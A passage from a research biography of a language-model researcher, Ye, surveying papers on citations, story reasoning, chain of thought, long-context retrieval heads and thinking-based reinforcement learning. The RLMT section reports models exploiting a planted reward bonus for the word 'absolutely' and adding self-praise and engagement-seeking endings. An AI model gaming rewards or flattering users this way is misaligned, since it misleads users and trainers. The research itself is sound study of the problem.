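G = (1/n) Σ φ(Eᵢ, sᵢ)

where φ is the second model's judgement of whether the cited passages Eᵢ support sentence sᵢ. The method picks the highest-scoring answer to each question and trains the first model to produce it, along with the citations and a list of the unsupported sentences.

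After training, the model can use that list to search again. When asked where the largest recorded wave occurred, it answered Lituya Bay, Alaska, but had no passage to support the claim. A search for the unsupported sentence found an article about a 1958 landslide there that caused a 524-metre wave. The model then rewrote its answer with a citation. It could do this for up to four rounds.

The table compares AGREE with a few-shot prompt that asks for citations, using Google's text-bison model. "Supported" measures how well the citations support the sentences, and "correct" measures how correct the answers are, both in percent.

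| Dataset | Supported, few-shot | Supported, AGREE | Correct, few-shot | Correct, AGREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.1 | 70.1 | 47.6 | 53.1 |
| StrategyQA | 13.6 | 39.2 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 47.3 | 73.2 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| QAMPARI (many answers) | 22.7 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Customer support | 30.2 | 57.2 | – | – |

Training used questions from only the first two of these datasets and a fact-checking set, so the improvement in citations carried over to new kinds of question. The answers improved much less. The support figures depend on the same kind of automatic judge that chose the training data, which can miss passages that only partly support a sentence. Ye and colleagues warned that a plausible but wrong citation could make a false statement more convincing.

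### Reasoning about stories

SatLM works best when a problem states its constraints fairly directly, which many real situations don't. Ye helped build a test for such situations in a project led by Zayne Sprague, a master's student whom Ye mentored from June to October 2023. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), short for "multistep soft reasoning", presents 756 problems based on stories, some of them about 1,000 words long. "Soft" refers to everyday inferences that are hard to write as formal rules.

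In the murder mysteries, the killer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The other suspect has only two of these, plus a suspicious detail that proves nothing. A program first decides these facts. GPT-4 then breaks each one down into smaller facts, some for the story and some that readers should already know. For example, the story might mention that a suspect had a key to the victim's study and leave the reader to infer that the suspect could get in. Filters reject smaller facts that give too much away, such as one containing the word "motive". Finally, GPT-4 writes the story a chapter at a time, because it tended to drop facts when it wrote a long story all at once.

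In other problems, the task is to work out where a character would look for an object that someone has moved, or how to divide three people between two jobs. In one story, the manager moves something from the fridge to the storage room while a barista is busy with latte art, so the barista would still look for it in the fridge.

People could reliably solve the stories, but in 2023 GPT-4 could not with any of the prompts or combinations of model and symbolic software that the team tried. GPT-4 had written the stories itself, which was easier than solving them because it was given the hidden facts. The same process can produce longer and harder stories as models improve. The paper was a spotlight presentation at the ICLR conference in 2024.

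### Explanations for models and for people

Ye's research statement, written near the end of the PhD, describes most of this work as using explanations to "steer" models. One approach checks a finished answer by examining its explanation, as the calibrators did. The other puts explanations in the prompt to show the model how to reason. In the talk *Steering Textual Reasoning with Explanations*, given at the University of California, Irvine, in March 2024, Ye (2024) also counted SatLM's formal specifications as explanations.

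Ye's long-term goal in the statement is for people working with models to do better at tasks such as programming and data analysis than people can alone. Ye acknowledges that explanations have "only achieved limited success in aiding humans across many tasks". Ye's experiments from these years leave that problem open, since they mostly tested whether explanations made models more accurate, not whether they helped people make decisions.

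Ye proposed that models take more initiative by flagging where they are unsure and requesting clarification. A person would read the model's explanation of that part and correct it. In the statement, Ye left open which forms of explanation and feedback would work best.

Ye also planned to combine formal reasoning with reasoning in ordinary language. In a criminal case, for example, the law may set exact conditions for a guilty verdict, but people can disagree about whether the evidence meets them. A solver could apply the conditions while a language model weighed the evidence. Ye wanted models to learn from a solver's feedback too. For instance, a model could look at which constraints conflict to find the mistake in a specification.

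### Completing the degree

Ye's CV lists Durrett, Ray Mooney, Eunsol Choi and Jonathan Berant as the dissertation committee and May 2024 as the expected graduation date. By a conference tutorial that June, Ye's biography listed the PhD as completed in 2024.

*Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) outlines a tutorial planned as a three-hour session at the NAACL conference, with Ye as one of seven presenters. The tutorial covered written explanations, attributions and methods for studying a model's internal workings. The outline distinguishes faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, from plausibility, whether people find it convincing. It cites Ye and Durrett's 2022 paper as evidence that explanations written by LLMs can be unreliable.

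Ye also helped organise the second Workshop on Natural Language Reasoning and Structured Explanations at that year's ACL conference. Durrett and Ben Lipkin were among the other organisers. According to Lipkin's website, the workshop took place in Bangkok in August 2024.

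## Princeton and the University of Alberta (2024 to 2026)

After the PhD, Ye became a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), a research initiative at Princeton University. The university's *Current Members* page lists Ye in the group of Danqi Chen, an associate professor of computer science and an associate director of PLI. Ye's papers list the Princeton affiliation from September 2024.

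Ye moved to Alberta later than planned. Ye's home page first gave July 2025 as the start date for the assistant professorship, then changed it to January 2026. In May 2026 the page still listed Ye as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, probably because Ye had not updated it.

### Where a chain of thought helps

In 2022, Ye and Durrett got mixed results from including explanations in prompts. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which Ye co-wrote with nine others, studied chains of thought on a much larger scale.

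They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared prompts asking for a chain of thought with prompts asking for just the answer. Across 1,218 comparisons, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

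The team found the same pattern in its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chains of thought helped little with commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. There were exceptions, such as StrategyQA, on which 10 of the 14 models improved significantly.

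To find out why, the researchers separated planning from calculation. A model first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for maths and a set of logical statements for logic. It then answered straight from the plan or worked through it in a chain of thought. In a third version, software carried out the plan, using SatLM for the logic problems. Having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it helped much more, and the software usually did better still. A chain of thought therefore helps mainly with carrying out steps, which software can often do more reliably.

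All of this work studied models given different prompts. The team suggested that models trained more heavily to reason might benefit on a wider range of tasks, and Ye tested this idea a year later.

### Following a procedure for thousands of words

By 2025, many language models could take in more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. In most tests of this ability, models had to find a few relevant facts in a long text and give a short answer. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also write long outputs that depend on information from many places in the text.

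Each of the six tasks gives the model a procedure to follow. One is to turn a web page into a table, and another is to plan a trip by trying out routes and backtracking when one fails. At every step there is exactly one correct entry:

yᵢ = π(X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here, X is the input, π is the procedure, and the other terms are the entries so far. A program can therefore check even a very long output.

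The table gives average scores for five of the 23 models at three output lengths.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.6 | 57.5 | 24.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning model) | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Two of the tasks count an output as correct only if every step is right, and a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But the models also became less reliable as they went on. On those two tasks, Ye and colleagues divided the outputs into quarters and gave the models the correct text up to the start of each quarter. The models still did worse in the later quarters, so earlier mistakes did not cause all of the later errors.

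These models are now well behind the best ones, so the scores say little about current systems.

### Finding the right passage

In Path Traversal, one of the LongProc tasks, the model receives a long list of connections between cities and must give the route from one city to another. Each city has only one outgoing connection, so the model only has to find the right line in the list at each step. Ye's next two projects studied how models find such information internally.

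A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand. Earlier researchers had identified "retrieval heads" by looking for heads that help copy a phrase from a long text into the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked instead for heads that connect a question to the passages needed to answer it. They called these heads QRHeads and gave each head h a score for each question q:

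score(h, q) = (1/|q|) Σ A(t → u)

The sum covers every token t in the question and every token u in the relevant passages, and A is the head's attention from t to u. If an average of 30% of the attention from the question's tokens goes to those passages, the score is 0.3. The researchers averaged each head's scores over 70 questions and kept the top 16 heads for smaller models, or 32 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

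To check that the heads mattered, they switched off the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model then almost completely failed to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Switching off 32 of the older retrieval heads, only eight of which were also in the first group, did much less damage.

The heads can also work as a search tool. The model reads a long text with a question, ranks the passages by how much attention the heads give them, and then answers from the top passages alone. On CLIPPER, where the task is to check claims about whole books, Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9% with the full book and 74.1% with only the five top-ranked chapters.

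The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B found nearly as many of the relevant chapters, 94.6% compared with 98.2%, but then scored only 24.4%, slightly less than with the full book. Its main difficulty was using the information it found. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a small model could do the searching for a larger one.

In a follow-up, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, used the heads while a model was writing. On Path Traversal, they found that the heads usually still ranked the right connection near the top of a long list, but gave it a smaller share of their attention. DySCO strengthens this signal before each new token:

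1. It runs part of the model and averages the attention of the QRHeads, combined with their attention at earlier steps.
2. It selects the tokens that receive most of this attention.
3. It multiplies the weight of those tokens by a fixed factor in every head, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and runs the full model.

For example, if the factor is 2 and the only selected token has a weight of 0.10, its new weight is 0.20 / 1.10, or about 0.18.

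With inputs of 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. On Path Traversal with 16,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 19 to 33, but only to 20 when the method used random heads. At 32,000 tokens, it rose only from 1 to 2. The method needs no training, but it increases the computation for each new token by about 60%. This adds little to the total computation when the input is long and the output is short.

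### Rewarding the response, not the reasoning

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each gets a score called a reward, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual method for reasoning relied on answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) extended this method to requests with no single correct answer, such as planning meals or outlining an essay. Adithya Bhaskar, of Princeton, and Ye were joint first authors.

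Their method is called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). It combines parts of two existing methods.

| Method | Reasoning before the response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Usually none | Score from a reward model |
| Learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Long chain of thought | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| RLMT | Long chain of thought | Score from a reward model |

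A reward model is a separate model that learns from human choices between pairs of responses to predict which ones people will prefer. RLMT looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)], where (z, y) ~ π_θ(· | x)

Here x is the user's request, z is the reasoning, y is the response, π_θ is the model being trained and r is the reward.

The reasoning z does not appear in r(x, y), so the reward model scores only the response. Training still changes the reasoning, because it makes the whole output more likely when the response scores well. In most experiments, the model wrote eight outputs for each request. If their average reward was 6, training would make an output with a reward of 8 more likely and one with a reward of 4 less likely.

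The researchers also tried scoring the reasoning along with the response. This lowered the average score on seven tests from 42.1 to 36.4, perhaps because the reward model had not learned to judge reasoning. But when only the response is scored, the objective doesn't directly require the reasoning to be true or to match the response. The study measured whether thinking improved responses and did not test whether the reasoning reliably explained them.

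### What thinking added

The models first learned the format from about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a plan and a response. They then trained with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a matching model for each thinking model, using the same requests and example responses but without the plans.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the other tests from 0 to 100.

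| Test | Original model | Trained without thinking | Trained with thinking (RLMT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | −7.0 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 32.1 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| ArenaHard v2 (chat) | 5.1 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Average of the chat tests | 10.1 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Creative writing | 55.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| PopQA (facts) | 36.4 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
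| MATH-500 (hard maths) | 45.2 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 75.6 | 61.2 | 57.1 |

Thinking added 8.2 points to the chat average, but the rest of the training had already added 25.7. Both trained models got worse at following simple instructions such as not using commas. The researchers attributed this to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response follows such instructions.

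The advantage in chat also appeared with other starting models. It was 3.3 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier training as an assistant, and 7.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The advantage depended on a good reward model. With a weaker one, the base Llama model's chat average with thinking fell from 35.4 to 14.8.

Language models judged the chat tests, and they may favor some of the same qualities in a response as the reward model. To check this, the researchers ranked responses to 50 requests themselves without knowing which model had written them. They ranked the thinking version of the basic Llama model above its non-thinking counterpart on 31 of the 50, a difference that could be due to chance.

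Thinking models also learned sooner to exploit a faulty reward. In one experiment, the researchers added a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's responses and 19% of the other model's. By step 100, both used it in almost every response. With the normal reward, the thinking model's responses more often contained self-praise and ended with an offer designed to keep the user talking. The other model added more bullet points.

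### Prompting a model to think and training it to

Training a model to plan can work very differently from prompting it to, which may explain why RLMT's results seem to conflict with the 2024 finding that chains of thought help mainly with maths and symbolic tasks. In the 2024 study, Sprague and colleagues only changed the prompt. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 42.0 to 21.8. The 2024 study also included one test with open-ended responses, where planning first helped only slightly.

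Most of the 2024 tests had a single correct answer, while the chat tests measured which response a judge preferred. Thinking made little difference on the RLMT tests that had correct answers, lowering the score on MMLU-Redux by 1.7 points and raising it on PopQA by 2.2. This fits the earlier finding.

The maths result is more surprising, since chains of thought had helped most with maths in the 2024 study. In RLMT, thinking lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 5.4 points and changed the scores of the other models trained in the same way by less than one point. This is probably because the models trained without thinking could still work through a problem in their responses, whereas the models without a chain of thought in the 2024 study had to answer immediately.

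### Agents that damage their own reports

Ye also worked on *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The paper, which appeared at the ACL conference, tested whether five of these agents could revise a report when a user asked for changes.

Each research question came with a list of points that a good report should cover, written by experts. After an agent wrote its first report, a language model acted as the user. It asked for a missing point, requested a change of format, or simply told the agent to reflect and revise. Another model then checked both versions against the list. The main measure was the break rate:

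break rate = points covered less well after the revision / points at least partly covered before it

The agents made over 90% of the requested changes in most cases, but they damaged other parts of the report. Averaged over the three kinds of request, each agent's break rate was between 16% and 28%. The rate was highest when the user asked for a missing point, at 31% on average. Four of the five agents covered less of the list after such a request than before.

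When asked to reflect, Perplexity's agent also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Agents undid their own corrections, too. By the fourth version of a report, Perplexity's agent still fully covered only 66% of the points it had been asked to add.

Chen and colleagues tried giving the revision to a separate model good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the break rate for missing-point requests from 29.6% to 10.7%, but the share of citations that supported their claims fell further than before. The causes remain unclear. To save money, the team used some cheaper models, including o4-mini for OpenAI's agent, so stronger agents may do better.

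### Work at Alberta

Ye's profile in the University of Alberta directory lists three current interests. The first is making language models better at reasoning about open-ended tasks, which was also the goal of RLMT. The others are making reinforcement learning for reasoning more robust and efficient, and building coding agents that use symbolic tools. The coding work combines learned models with formal software, as Ye's first papers did. On the home page, Ye advertised for a remote intern to work on language models and code, preferably with some experience of program analysis.

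Ye is teaching Machine Learning I, an introductory course on the statistics and mathematics of the field, in autumn 2026. The University of Alberta timetable also lists Ye as the instructor for Topics in Artificial Intelligence from January to April 2027.

Neither Ye's home page nor the Alberta profile includes a statement on AI risk or governance.
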